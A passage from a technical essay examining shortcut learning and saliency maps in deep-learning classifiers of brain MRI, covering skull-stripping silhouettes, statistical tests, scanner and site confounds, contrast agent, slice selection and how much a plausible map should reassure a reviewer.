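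This gave eight versions of the input, counting those with and without the skull. The researchers trained a network on each version 30 times, using ten random divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights. They left out the runs that failed to converge. Each division kept all of a person's scans in the same set. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Image | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
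|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grey scale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

The right-hand column supports the study's main conclusion. A network given little more than a silhouette of the brain is nearly as accurate as one given the whole grey-scale image, so this level of accuracy doesn't require the contrast between grey and white matter.

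Skull stripping raises accuracy by 15.6 points at the lowest threshold but only 3.6 at the highest. This is probably because the high threshold turns the fluid around the brain black, which exposes the brain's surface even when the skull is still in the image. The network could then use the brain's outline without a mask. At this threshold, its accuracy on whole-head images is about 7 points higher than on the grey-scale versions, although the black-and-white images contain much less information.

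Binarisation doesn't isolate shape perfectly, because some information about tissue brightness survives as shape. A voxel at the brain's surface that is half tissue and half fluid becomes black or white depending on its brightness, and a dark lesion in the white matter may become a hole in the binary image.

### Not significant doesn't mean equal

The study reports little evidence of a difference between the grey-scale skull-stripped version and its black-and-white counterparts. It relies on McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same scans and ignores every scan on which both are right or both are wrong. If only the first classifier is right on $b$ scans and only the second on $c$, the exact two-sided test asks how often a fair coin tossed $n = b + c$ times would give a split at least this uneven:

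$$p = 2 \sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n} \qquad (b \neq c)$$

Each test set contained about 297 scans. Suppose 25 of them are classified correctly only by the grey-scale network, and 15 only by the silhouette network. The difference is 10 scans, or 3.4 percentage points, which is about the average gap in the table at the lowest threshold. The test gives $p = 0.15$, so the difference is not significant even before correction for multiple testing. The test would usually miss a real advantage of this size.

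The study's own counts show that its tests were too insensitive to establish that a gap of 2 or 3 points is zero. The researchers compared the grey-scale skull-stripped version with the seven others on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in every run. Of the 600 tests, 120 were significant after correction. The three black-and-white skull-stripped versions accounted for 8, 1 and 4 of these, and the whole head at the highest threshold accounted for 7. The other 100 must belong to the three weakest versions, whose average accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower. There were at most 270 tests for those three, so even gaps this large were significant in only about four tests out of ten.

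McNemar's test also treats the 297 scans in a test set as independent, but they came from only about 54 people. The classifier tends to be right on both scans of the same person or wrong on both, so the data contain less information than 297 independent scans would.

To show that two versions are practically equal, researchers would have to choose in advance the smallest difference that matters, say 3 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The averages here are 3.5, 2.1 and 0.1 points below the grey-scale version. We can reasonably infer that tissue contrast adds little for this network, but we can't conclude that it adds nothing.

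This finding may not hold for other networks. The researchers arrived at this small network by shrinking a larger design until it stopped overfitting. They acknowledge that they optimised it for the grey-scale skull-stripped scans and have not tested more complex designs. A larger network with more training data might extract useful information from the tissue contrast where this one couldn't.

### Is the outline a shortcut or a sign of disease?

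Tinauer and colleagues describe their result as shortcut learning caused by skull stripping. But to the extent that the outline differs because patients have lost brain tissue, a network that uses it is using a sign of the disease rather than a shortcut.

Two results support this more charitable reading. First, the network reached 78.0% on whole-head images at the highest threshold, which had no edge from skull stripping. Second, in the 2022 study, Tinauer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to just the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles in each scan, and it matched the best conventional network's balanced accuracy of 82.0%. The program that measured the volumes didn't use the brain masks given to the networks, so errors in those masks can't explain the result, and real atrophy is evidently enough to reach this accuracy.

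The artefact explanation is still possible, because a network may use a mask error even when atrophy alone would be enough. The 2022 paper cites evidence that skull-stripping programs can be biased by the patient group, and the researchers say they can't rule out such an effect. If a program tends to cut patients' brains slightly tighter than controls', the silhouettes will differ by more than the disease explains. Binarising the images won't reveal this bias, because a shrunken brain and a badly cut healthy one produce the same kind of silhouette.

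Some features have a medical cause but are as fragile as a shortcut. Atrophy widens the fluid-filled gap between brain and skull, and a skull-stripping program may follow the brain's surface differently where the gap is wide. The disease would cause the resulting error, but the error would change if a hospital switched to another program.

The disagreement is partly about what the networks are for. The 2025 paper calls volumetry a well-established feature and contrasts it with the microstructural changes in grey and white matter that the researchers had hoped the networks would use. By that standard, a network that learns to use brain volume is a disappointment, because a logistic regression on three measurements classifies about as well. That is a fair criticism of the network's usefulness, but it doesn't make brain volume a shortcut.

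A network that detects real atrophy from the brain's outline can still misdiagnose patients, because the outline is a poor guide to what caused the shrinkage. Other dementias also shrink the brain, and these networks learned to distinguish Alzheimer's patients only from healthy people. At a memory clinic, a network that responds mainly to general shrinkage could label most patients with another dementia as having Alzheimer's disease.

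On present evidence, shape and volume are enough for these networks to reach nearly all of their accuracy. The studies don't show how much of the shape information came from the brain and how much came from the program that cut the brain out of the scan.

### How much of the finding depends on the maps

The accuracies in the table do not depend on the saliency maps. They show that the silhouette is enough for a network trained on silhouettes, but the grey-scale network could have reached a similar accuracy in another way. To argue that it also used the outline, the researchers compared its maps with those of the other versions, so this argument does depend on LRP.

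The evidence here is weaker because the maps again used the $z^+$ rule, which did poorly in the benchmark by Siegel and colleagues and may shift relevance towards high-contrast boundaries. A skull-stripped brain has a strong boundary all around it, so LRP might highlight the edge even if the network mainly used something else. The 2025 paper remarks that convolutional networks seem to focus on high-contrast regions, but attributes this to the networks. Maps alone can't show whether the network relies on edges or the mapping method exaggerates their relevance.

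The comparison may also overstate the evidence for a shared strategy. Maps for the grey-scale skull-stripped scans had an average correlation of 0.58 with maps for silhouettes, but only 0.13 with maps for grey-scale whole heads. Black voxels outside the brain get zero relevance under this rule in every skull-stripped version, and these shared zeros raise the first correlation if the calculation covers the whole volume.

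The size of this effect can be estimated. Let the brain fill a share $f$ of the volume, and let relevance inside it have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in both maps. If the two maps are completely unrelated inside the brain and zero outside, their correlation is still

$$\rho = \frac{(1-f)\,\mu^2}{\sigma^2 + (1-f)\,\mu^2}$$

With $f = 0.2$, this gives 0.44 if $\sigma = \mu$ and 0.17 if $\sigma = 2\mu$. Part of the 0.58 could therefore come from voxels where neither map contains any information.

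The study also measured the overlap between the regions that hold the top 40% of relevance, which shared zeros don't inflate. Maps from the black-and-white skull-stripped images had a 24% to 31% overlap with the grey-scale skull-stripped maps, while whole-head maps had at most 10%. The black-and-white maps are therefore closer to the grey-scale maps than the whole-head maps are, though more than two thirds of the combined area isn't shared.

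The comparison lacks a baseline, such as the overlap between maps from two networks trained on identical grey-scale scans with different starting weights. If that overlap were also about 30%, the silhouette networks' maps would match the grey-scale network's as closely as a retrained grey-scale network's would. If it were 70%, the grey-scale network would probably be using something that the silhouettes lack.

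### Can registration remove the outline?

In *An unexpected confounder*, Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024) report that networks use brain shape when they classify scans from different databases, even where shape should have no clinical relevance. Standard pipelines often apply only affine registration, a linear method that leaves local differences in the brain's outline. Dauchelle and colleagues propose adding a deformable registration that aligns the brains' contours, and they report that this removes the confounding effect of shape on classification.

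This seems to contradict the results from Graz. Tinauer and colleagues registered every scan nonlinearly in their 2025 study, and the silhouettes still gave 78.1% accuracy. In the 2022 study, accuracy on skull-stripped scans rose from 77.7% to 82.1% when the researchers added nonlinear registration. If overall brain size had been the main cue, warping all brains to the same template should have lowered accuracy.

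The two kinds of registration have different aims, however. Dauchelle and colleagues align the brain contours, while the Graz group aligned the scans with a template. For the 2025 study, the Graz group drew each brain mask on the original scan and warped it along with the image, so if a mask included a strip of membrane or cut off some cortex, the warped mask did too. Registration made the outlines much more alike, but small local differences could remain, and the 2025 paper notes that nonlinear registration doesn't fully correct for atrophy.

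The studies also removed, or tried to remove, different things. Differences in brain shape unrelated to disease are a nuisance when the task is to classify scans from different databases, but the brain's outline also shows some of the atrophy that distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. A registration that aligned the contours perfectly would remove both the skull-stripping errors and the atrophy visible at the surface, which could make a network more robust across hospitals but less sensitive to the disease.

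Warping every brain to the same template may remove the outline as a cue but create another. The program has to stretch a shrunken brain more than a healthy one, and the interpolation that fills in the new voxels can blur the image differently in the two groups. The 2022 paper cites a study of age prediction in which artefacts of nonlinear registration could drive the network's predictions.

Researchers could settle much of this by aligning the contours of the ADNI brains with the method of Dauchelle and colleagues, then training one network on the aligned grey-scale scans and another on the aligned masks alone. Accuracy near 50% on the masks would show that the alignment had removed the usable information in the outline. If accuracy on the grey-scale scans then stayed near 80%, the network could do without that information. A large drop would mean that the network had depended on shape,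 but it would still be unclear whether the lost information came from real atrophy or from errors in the masks.

### What to check when a map marks the skull

Several likely causes are visible in the scans and their processing records, so a reviewer can check for them before experimenting on the network.

If the scans are skull-stripped, the reviewer should draw the edge of each brain mask on the original scan and look for leftover scalp, membranes or eyes, and for missing cortex. Small errors matter because the brain has a large surface. A sphere with a radius of 67 mm has about the volume of a brain, and moving its edge inwards by 1 mm removes 4.4% of that volume. An error that is barely visible on a slice can therefore look like substantial atrophy if it extends around the whole brain.

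Repeat scans help to separate real brain shrinkage from errors by the skull-stripping program. A brain doesn't shrink by 4% within a week, so if two scans taken a few days apart give masks that differ by that much, the difference comes from the program. Running a second program on the same scans also helps. *SynthStrip* (2022) describes a skull-stripping tool that gives highly consistent masks for the same person even when image contrast changes a great deal. If two programs disagree more for patients than for controls, the masks contain information about the diagnosis.

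Men have larger heads than women on average, so head size predicts the label if the groups contain different proportions of men. The 2022 study from Graz describes matching by age but not by sex, and its unregistered and rigidly registered scans kept their original size. *50 shades of overfitting* (Druzhinina, Kondrateva and Burnaev, 2021) addresses a related problem, networks that overfit to brain volume. It compares Grad-CAM maps of networks that predict sex under different kinds of preprocessing, and proposes a form of data augmentation to counter the reliance on volume.

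A reviewer can estimate how accurate a classifier could be using head size alone. If head size is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and the averages differ by $d$ standard deviations, the best threshold has a balanced accuracy of $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0.3 gives only 56%. The Graz network reached 71.3% on unregistered whole heads. Matching that with head size alone would require a difference of 1.1 standard deviations, which a moderate sex imbalance between the groups wouldn't produce. Head size is therefore unlikely to explain all of the network's accuracy, although it could have contributed.

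Preprocessing can also change the apparent size of a head. The pipeline in *A Low-Cost Three-Dimensional DenseNet Neural Network for Alzheimer’s Disease Early Discovery* stretched or squeezed every scan to 256 slices, regardless of the scanned volume's width. A head 150 mm wide would span 226 slices if the original volume was 170 mm wide, but only 188 if it was 204 mm wide. If patients and controls had different scanning protocols, the network could tell them apart by the proportions of their heads.

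**Defacing.** Some institutions remove or blur the face before sharing scans so that nobody can recognise the person. Depending on the program, this may leave a flat surface or an empty region at the front of the head. These marks are harmless if every scan in the dataset went through the same program, but a classifier can use them as a shortcut if, for instance, the patients come from a defaced public collection and the controls from the hospital's own archive. A reviewer can usually spot the problem by looking at a few scans from each group in profile and checking how each collection was prepared. Skull stripping after defacing removes most of the marks, but if the defacing program cut into the brain by mistake, the missing tissue will still show.

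A saliency map may appear to highlight the skull because of misregistration. Researchers often display maps on a template brain, and if a scan is misaligned with the template by a few millimetres, relevance from the cortex appears on the template's skull. Displaying the map on the exact scan that entered the network avoids this error.

The problem is more serious if the scan itself was misaligned before it entered the network, because alignment can fail more often in one group. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) examined a scan from a brain tumour collection after nonlinear registration. The scan matched the template closely overall, but most of the remaining deviations were near the borders of the lesion and the ventricles. Alzheimer's disease enlarges the ventricles, so patients' scans may fit the template worse than controls' scans. A reviewer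 can measure how well each registered brain overlaps with the template and compare the groups. If the overlap alone predicts the diagnosis, the network may have learned how badly a scan fits the template.

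## When the cause is the scanner, noise, motion or the choice of slices

A strip of scalp or a badly cut brain mask has a specific location, so a faithful map can highlight it. Noise, head movement or a change of scanner slightly alters nearly every voxel, so a network can pick it up almost anywhere in the head, including in the structures that the disease affects. The choice of slices can also give the network a cue, even when every voxel is normal.

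| Cause | Trace in the image | Why it may predict the diagnosis | What a faithful map might mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and protocol | Contrast between tissues, sharpness | Patients and controls come from different hospitals | Borders between tissues, including those of the hippocampus |
| Thermal noise | Random variation in every voxel | One group had faster scans or smaller voxels | Speckle throughout the head |
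| Head motion | Blur, ripples, faint copies of edges | Patients find it harder to lie still | The cortex, or bands in the air |
| Contrast agent | Bright blood vessels and membranes | Doctors inject it when they suspect certain diseases | Large veins, parts of the ventricles |
| Choice of slice | Height and direction of the slice | People pick the slice that shows the disease best | Eyes, sinuses, base of the skull |

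### A map gives the place, not the property

As at the brain's edge, relevance on a region doesn't show whether the network responded to its brightness, graininess, sharpness or shape.

The three-input classifier from earlier gives the hippocampus a weight of −2. Suppose a healthy hippocampus has a brightness of 0.5 under one scan protocol, and atrophy lowers it to 0.4. A second protocol makes grey matter darker relative to white matter, so a healthy hippocampus has a brightness of 0.4 there too. Gradient times input then gives a relevance of −2 × 0.4 = −0.8 both for a patient on the first protocol and for a healthy person on the second. Both maps mark the hippocampus, as a radiologist would hope, but a reader can't tell from them whether the cause is disease or protocol. Scaling each scan to zero mean and unit variance doesn't solve this, because it preserves the relative brightness of the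 tissues.

This kind of overlap is likely in practice. Sharpness and contrast are easiest to measure where two tissues meet, and the hippocampus, the cortex and the ventricles all have such borders. If a network recognises a scanner by the sharpness of its images, its saliency map may therefore highlight the regions that matter in Alzheimer's disease.

### Manufacturer and protocol

Manufacturers build their scanners and reconstruction software differently, and hospitals choose their own settings. Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, tested how much of these differences remains after preprocessing. They used T1-weighted scans from four collections: two phases of ADNI, a Parkinson's disease collection and an amyotrophic lateral sclerosis collection. They stripped the skulls, corrected the bias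 field, registered the scans nonlinearly and normalised their brightness. Three convolutional networks could still tell GE, Philips and Siemens scanners apart, with average accuracy above 98% in three of the collections and 93–96% in the Parkinson's collection.

The differences between manufacturers' scans are not fixed, though. Kushol and colleagues also measured the contrast-to-noise ratio, which compares differences in brightness with the noise. Philips scans had the highest average ratio in the first phase of ADNI (50, against 21 for GE and 19 for Siemens) but the lowest in the second (12, against 18 for GE and 34 for Siemens). A cue that a network learns in one study may therefore be absent or reversed in the next, even if the manufacturers are the same.

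The researchers then trained disease classifiers on one manufacturer's scans and tested them on scans from the other two. The table shows the accuracy of ADDFormer, a transformer that classifies slices from the middle of the brain and did best overall.

| Task | Manufacturer in training | Tested on the same manufacturer | Tested on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (first ADNI phase) | GE | 86% | 86% |
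| | Philips | 85% | 71% |
| | Siemens | 88% | 79% |
| Parkinson's | GE | 88% | 63% |
| | Philips | 82% | 67% |
| | Siemens | 72% | 60% |

These drops show that what the networks learned, which may have been sound, often doesn't carry over to scans that look different. They aren't proof of shortcut learning. Each network trained on scans from a single manufacturer, so the manufacturer couldn't help it tell patients from controls. Even if the networks had trained on all three manufacturers' scans together, the manufacturer would be a poor shortcut for Alzheimer's disease here, because predicting the disease from the manufacturer alone gives a balanced accuracy of at most 55% in the first ADNI phase.

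More worryingly, age may have distorted the Parkinson's results. The collection had 123 GE scans of patients but only 34 of controls, and Kushol and colleagues filled such gaps with controls from the second phase of ADNI. Balancing the groups would have taken about 90 added controls for GE, 75 for Philips and fewer than 20 for Siemens. The healthy participants in that phase of ADNI averaged about 75 years old, and the Parkinson's patients about 62. Unless the researchers picked unusually young controls, a network could do well by labelling older-looking brains as healthy. Accuracy was higher for GE and Philips than for Siemens, and the researchers suggest the added controls as a possible reason. A map of this shortcut would probably mark the ventricles and the cortex, because both change with age.

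Kushol and colleagues found all this by measuring accuracy, without saliency maps. They also tried to remove the manufacturer's effect with ComBat, a statistical method that estimates how each site shifts and stretches a measurement and then undoes it. They treated every voxel as a separate measurement, which amounts roughly to

$$x^{*}_v = \frac{x_v - \gamma_v}{\delta_v}$$

where $\gamma_v$ and $\delta_v$ are the shift and the stretch that the method estimates for voxel $v$ on that manufacturer's scanners, after allowing for age and sex. In most cases the corrected scans gave no better results. The Alzheimer's network trained on GE scans even fell from 86% to 76% on the other manufacturers' scans. The researchers suspect that ComBat is unsuitable for whole images. One likely reason is that sharpness depends on how neighbouring voxels relate to each other, which a separate correction for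 each voxel can't restore.

*Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* also found that correcting for intensity differences didn't hide where scans came from. Networks identified which of 41 sites a scan came from with 85% accuracy both before and after the correction. Another network received only deformation maps, which record how much a registration program had to stretch or shrink each part of the brain to fit a template. These maps contain no tissue brightness, yet the network still identified the right site 54% of the time. Differences between participants may partly explain this, since sites that recruit people of different ages and diagnoses will have scans with different average anatomy. A saliency map for such a network could be faithful and mark real anatomy, even though the network was only recognising the site.

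### A Parkinson's classifier that satisfied the clinicians

The database behind that experiment, 1,880 scans from 41 sites, also produced a case where saliency maps gave false reassurance. MIDAS's *Parkinson's Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*, a University of Michigan account of a talk by Mathias Wilms, describes a network that detected Parkinson's disease with about 80% accuracy. Its saliency maps marked regions that matched the known pathology, and the clinicians said they trusted the system. But when the team left one site out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy dropped suddenly.

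In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder, Wilms and colleagues looked for the reason inside the network. They retrained the classifier on the 1,880 scans, froze every layer except the last, and replaced that layer with one that predicted something other than Parkinson's from the same features.

| What the last layer predicted | Number of classes | Accuracy |
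|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's or healthy (original layer) | 2 | 74% |
| Sex | 2 | 75% |
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% |
| Site | 41 | 71% |

The new layer could only weigh the frozen features, so those features must already have contained information about scanner and site, although nobody had given the network either during training. The result for sex is less impressive than it looks, because 262 of the 402 test scans came from men and always predicting "male" would have scored 65%.

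The MIDAS experiment doesn't by itself support the paper's conclusion that the network had learned the scanner instead of the disease, because a network can carry information that it doesn't use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites clinical research in which networks often encoded age or sex, but this didn't always lead to unfair predictions. Even a network with random weights may carry information about the scanner, so repeating the experiment on one would show how much of the 79% came from training.

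Souza and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which splits the association between a person's true and predicted diagnosis into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through the site or scanner that the new layer assigned to the scan. The direct and indirect parts were nearly equal for sites (1.490 and 1.499), but the direct part was larger for scanners (2.003 against 0.728). They didn't run the analysis for sex, which had no significant association with Parkinson's disease in these data.

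The mediation analysis makes a shortcut more plausible, but the original classifier may still have used only anatomy. One source of scans, OASIS, contributed only healthy people, so the new layer might assign a scan to OASIS because the brain looks healthy. The assigned site would then seem to explain the predicted diagnosis even without a shortcut. The drop in performance at the site left out of training is stronger evidence of a shortcut, although it could also occur if patients there were at a different stage of the disease.

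Saliency maps were useful here only after the problem had been found. MIDAS reports that separate maps for each scanner configuration pointed to subtle differences that nobody could see in the scans. Averaging the maps across all scanners would have blurred these differences together.

Some scanner faults are easier to see. Souza and colleagues plotted the network's features in two dimensions and found a small group of scans separate from the rest. They tentatively link this group to poor image quality, because they found ring artefacts in the scans from one site. If a network relied on the rings, a faithful map might show arcs crossing anatomical borders, which a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing.

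### Noise and head motion

Thermal noise comes from the patient's body and the scanner's electronics, and it adds a small random value to every voxel. Its strength relative to the signal depends on the scanning protocol. Other things being equal, a voxel's signal is proportional to its volume, so a voxel of 0.94 × 0.94 × 1.2 mm has 12% less signal than one of 1 × 1 × 1.2 mm. Kushol and colleagues list both sizes among the protocols in the first phase of ADNI. Resampling also changes the noise. If a new voxel falls midway between two old ones, the program averages them, which reduces independent noise by 29%.

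A network can estimate the noise level by combining many voxels, even though no single voxel reveals it. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, an estimate from $N$ voxels has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2N}$, or 0.07% for a million brain voxels. A 1% difference in noise level between two scanners would be about fourteen times that error, so it would be easy to detect.

The corresponding map is almost useless to a reviewer. A simple noise detector compares each voxel with the mean of its neighbours, $\bar{x}_v$:

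$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_v (x_v - \bar{x}_v)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_v} \approx \frac{2}{N}\,(x_v - \bar{x}_v)$$

The approximation ignores each voxel's small effect on its neighbours' means. The sign of the gradient depends on whether noise happened to make the voxel brighter or darker than its surroundings. The map therefore looks speckled, but so do raw gradient maps of sound networks. If a reviewer averages the maps of many people, the signed values cancel out, while absolute values leave a haze. Skull stripping removes noise in the air but leaves it in the brain.

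Head motion produces more structured artifacts. A scanner builds a structural image from measurements collected over several minutes. If the head moves during that time, the measurements don't fit together, and the image shows blur, ripples or faint copies of bright edges. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) gives two ways disease can cause this motion: Parkinson's disease may cause tremor, and dementia can make it harder to follow instructions to lie still.

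Suppose 40% of patients and 10% of controls move enough to leave visible traces in their scans. A network that detected only movement would have a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. On whole-head scans, its saliency map might highlight the copies of the scalp that appear in the air, which a reviewer could recognise. Skull stripping removes those copies and leaves only the traces within the brain. Motion blur softens the border between the cortex and the white matter, so a network that detects blur could produce much the same map as one that measures cortical thickness.

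Movement is a sign of disease in these examples, but an unreliable one, because better head padding or a faster scan would remove it from the images without changing the disease. A neurologist can also see a tremor without an MRI scanner, so a network that relied on tremor would add little.

Checking whether patients moved more than controls is difficult because motion scores can vary by scanner. One measure Kushol and colleagues used, the entropy focus criterion, is meant to detect motion. In the Parkinson's collection it averaged 24 for GE scans, 4 for Siemens and 3 for Philips. People on GE scanners are unlikely to have moved that much more, so the measure probably also responds to some other property of the images. A reviewer should therefore compare motion scores between patients and controls on the same scanner and protocol.

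### Contrast agent and image quality in hospital scans

Research studies screen participants and standardise protocols, while hospitals scan whoever needs a scan and choose the protocol to suit the suspected disease. *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) compared dementia classifiers on ADNI data and on routine scans from 39 hospitals in Greater Paris. On the hospital scans, differences in image quality and in the use of a contrast agent raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points, and the classifiers performed very poorly without these cues.

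Gadolinium is a contrast agent that doctors inject to make blood vessels and some diseased tissue appear bright. They often use it to look for tumours or inflammation, but have less reason to use it when investigating memory loss. If 20% of the dementia patients and 70% of the controls had received it, a network that labelled every scan without gadolinium as dementia would have a balanced accuracy of 75%.

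*Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* explains how researchers graded the scans in the Paris archive. They graded each scan separately for tissue contrast, motion and noise, from 0 (good) to 2 (bad). Any scan with a 2 went into the lowest quality class. A separate label recorded whether the patient had received gadolinium.

With such labels, researchers can set how often each cue occurs among patients and controls. The Paris study exposed the problem with a test that needs no saliency map. It varied the imbalance between the two groups in the training data and measured the effect on the results. A network can't gain from recognising gadolinium if it is equally common in both groups, so the change in accuracy shows how much the cue had helped.

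A map might have helped with the contrast agent, because gadolinium brightens specific parts of the brain. It brightens the large veins at the surface, and relevance there should make a reviewer suspicious. But it also brightens the choroid plexus, a tissue inside the ventricles. On a coarse map, a network that detects gadolinium there would seem to be measuring the ventricles, whose enlargement is a standard sign of dementia. Poor image quality has no specific location, so a map is even less likely to identify it.

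*Real‐world brain imaging in a population‐based cohort enables accurate markers for dementia* reports that the Paris study's balanced accuracy was only 64.1% on a task considered easy in research data. People scanned in hospital usually have some complaint, so even those without dementia are harder to tell from people with dementia than healthy volunteers are. The better results on ADNI are therefore not proof that the classifiers there used shortcuts.

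### Slices that people chose

The people who assemble a dataset can introduce a cue. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports several experiments in which tumour classification was highly accurate even without any information about the tumour. The paper attributes this to the dataset being made up of two-dimensional slices chosen by radiologists. It adds that no other paper using the dataset mentions this bias.

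*Content-Based Image Retrieval Using Spatial Layout Information* describes how slices were chosen for a collection of contrast-enhanced tumour scans from two Chinese hospitals. The researchers took the slice on which the tumour was largest and between one and ten slices next to it. This makes the rest of the picture depend on the tumour's position. The pituitary gland, for example, lies at the base of the brain, so a horizontal slice through a pituitary tumour usually also shows the base of the skull and often the eyes. Even with the tumour covered, someone could make a good guess at its type from these surroundings.

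A tumour's location is legitimate evidence about what it is, but a radiologist has already found the tumour and revealed its location by choosing the slice. In a hospital, a network given a whole volume would have to find the tumour itself, and one given single slices would need someone to choose them in the same way.

If a classifier relies on the height of the slice, its saliency map could highlight the eyes, the sinuses or the base of the skull. The haemorrhage network that marked the eye sockets and sinuses on low slices may have been relying on slice height. For pituitary tumours, the map may not reveal this problem, because the gland lies so close to the sinuses that a coarse map could cover both.

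When a dataset combines several collections, a network can use an image's source to help predict its class. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* examined 7,216 slices that a popular public dataset had taken from three older ones. In the test set, 391 of the 400 images without a tumour matched one of the sources, Br35H, but only 96 of the 1,200 tumour images did. Labelling every Br35H image tumour-free and every other image a tumour would give a balanced accuracy of 95%. The source is much less useful for telling glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumours apart. Choosing the most common class for each source in the training data gives an accuracy of 42% on the full four-way task, while the six networks in the benchmark reached 94.5–95.6%. The networks must have used much more than the source, but the source could explain a good part of their success on images without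 a tumour.

Slices from one patient also resemble each other, and 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. On the 773 test images with no such duplicate and no known patient in common with the training data, the networks were 90.3–91.7% accurate. The filter also changed the mix of test images by discarding nearly all of those from one of the three sources, so the drop isn't purely an effect of removing familiar images.

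The benchmark found the duplicates and the imbalance by comparing images, without using saliency maps. Its maps passed the weight-randomisation test but matched experts' tumour outlines poorly, either because the mapping methods were inaccurate or because the networks also used the areas around the tumours.

The study also ran the networks on images with the brain region set to zero. An accuracy well above 25% on these would show that the rest of the image contains a cue. That cue could be the edge of the blank area rather than the background, since the edge still shows the shape of the head and therefore roughly the height of the slice.

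### Different maps for different groups

Maps can also differ between groups of people for reasons other than scanner or site. Souza and colleagues mention a network that predicted sex from the brain scans of 4,547 children aged nine and ten. Its accuracy varied with race, socioeconomic status and stage of puberty. The network correctly classified the following shares of each group:

| | Boys | Girls |
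|---|---|---|
| White | 90.3% | 86.5% |
| Black | 81.1% | 89.3% |

The maps also differed between the groups in brain regions that earlier research had associated with puberty. Pubertal development scores differed significantly between Black and White children of the same sex. These differences suggest that the network treated signs of puberty as signs of sex. Girls usually enter puberty earlier than boys, so a child of this age who shows signs of puberty is more likely to be a girl.

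The accuracies fit this explanation if the Black children were further into puberty on average. The network was 9.2 points less accurate for Black boys than for White boys, but 2.8 points more accurate for Black girls than for White girls. Averaged over both sexes, the gap is 3.2 points. Much of the difference for boys therefore comes from the network's greater tendency to classify Black children as girls. A saliency map doesn't show a network's threshold for choosing between two answers, so finding this tendency required the accuracies.

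Here the maps suggested a specific explanation that the accuracies alone could not have revealed, but they couldn't confirm it. Maps of two groups can differ simply because their brains differ, even if the network processes both in the same way. The scans also came from several centres, so the scanner could have contributed if the groups were unevenly distributed among them. Comparing Black and White children at the same stage of puberty and on the same scanner would separate these possibilities.

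### Comparing rankings across a whole dataset

Achara and colleagues developed a method for cues that people can't see in individual scans. They call it OSCAR and tried it on ADNI scans, with sex as the possible shortcut in an Alzheimer's classifier. It compares saliency maps from three networks:

- the classifier under review;
- a classifier for the same disease, trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes;
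- a network trained on the same balanced data to predict sex.

For every test scan, the method divides each network's map into regions, averages the relevance in each region and ranks the regions by that average. It then takes each region's median rank over all scans, giving one ranking per network. If the classifier under review relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex network's more than the disease alone would explain.

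A partial correlation measures this. Write $r_{TS}$ for the correlation between the rankings of the classifier under review and the sex network, $r_{TB}$ for that between the classifier under review and the balanced classifier, and $r_{SB}$ for that between the sex network and the balanced classifier. The usual formula is

$$r_{TS \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

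With $r_{TS} = 0.6$, $r_{TB} = 0.7$ and $r_{SB} = 0.4$, the result is 0.49, so the classifier shares something with the sex network that the balanced classifier lacks. With $r_{TS} = 0.28$, the result would be zero, because the balanced classifier would account for all the resemblance.

Achara and colleagues report that their measures are stable when the networks are retrained with new seeds, vary with how strongly the shortcut is associated with the label in the training data, and can distinguish localised from diffuse shortcuts. This makes the method more promising for scanner effects than looking at maps one by one. A reviewer could replace the sex network with one that predicts the scanner.

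The comparison still shows only which regions each network uses, not which features of those regions. The hippocampus may rank first for both a disease network and a scanner network, because of its volume in one case and its sharp borders in the other. Achara and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence as correlational. The method also needs a balanced training set, which for scanner effects means patients and controls from every scanner. No such set exists if one scanner supplied all the patients and another all the controls, which is also when a scanner shortcut is most likely.

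## Why a map cannot be judged correct by eye

A reviewer judges a saliency map by comparing it with what they know about the disease. For example, they can see that the map marks the hippocampus, and they know that Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus. But they can't see the network's calculation, so they can't check whether the map matches it.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls judging a map by its agreement with prior knowledge the pitfall of plausibility. The paper argues that prior knowledge about a task is independent of the network, so agreement with it provides no useful information about the network's inner mechanism. This claim is slightly too strong, because a plausible map is some evidence that a network is sound if sound networks produce plausible maps more often than networks with shortcuts do.

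### How much a plausible map should reassure

Let $p$ be the share of networks that rely on a shortcut, $q_1$ the share of those that get a plausible map anyway, and $q_0$ the share of sound networks that get one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a shortcut once the reviewer has seen a plausible map:

$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{plausible}) = \frac{p\,q_1}{p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0}$$

Suppose $p$ is 30% and $q_0$ is 80%. If only 10% of shortcut networks got plausible maps, seeing one would lower the probability of a shortcut from 30% to 5%. If 60% did, the probability would fall only to 24%. If 80% did, it would stay at 30%, as happens with a method that traces edges whatever the network has learned. The reviewer can't tell from the map which rate applies, because the map could look the same in each case.

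For brain scans, there are reasons to think that $q_1$ is high.

- The mapping method may draw anatomy by itself, as guided backpropagation tends to.
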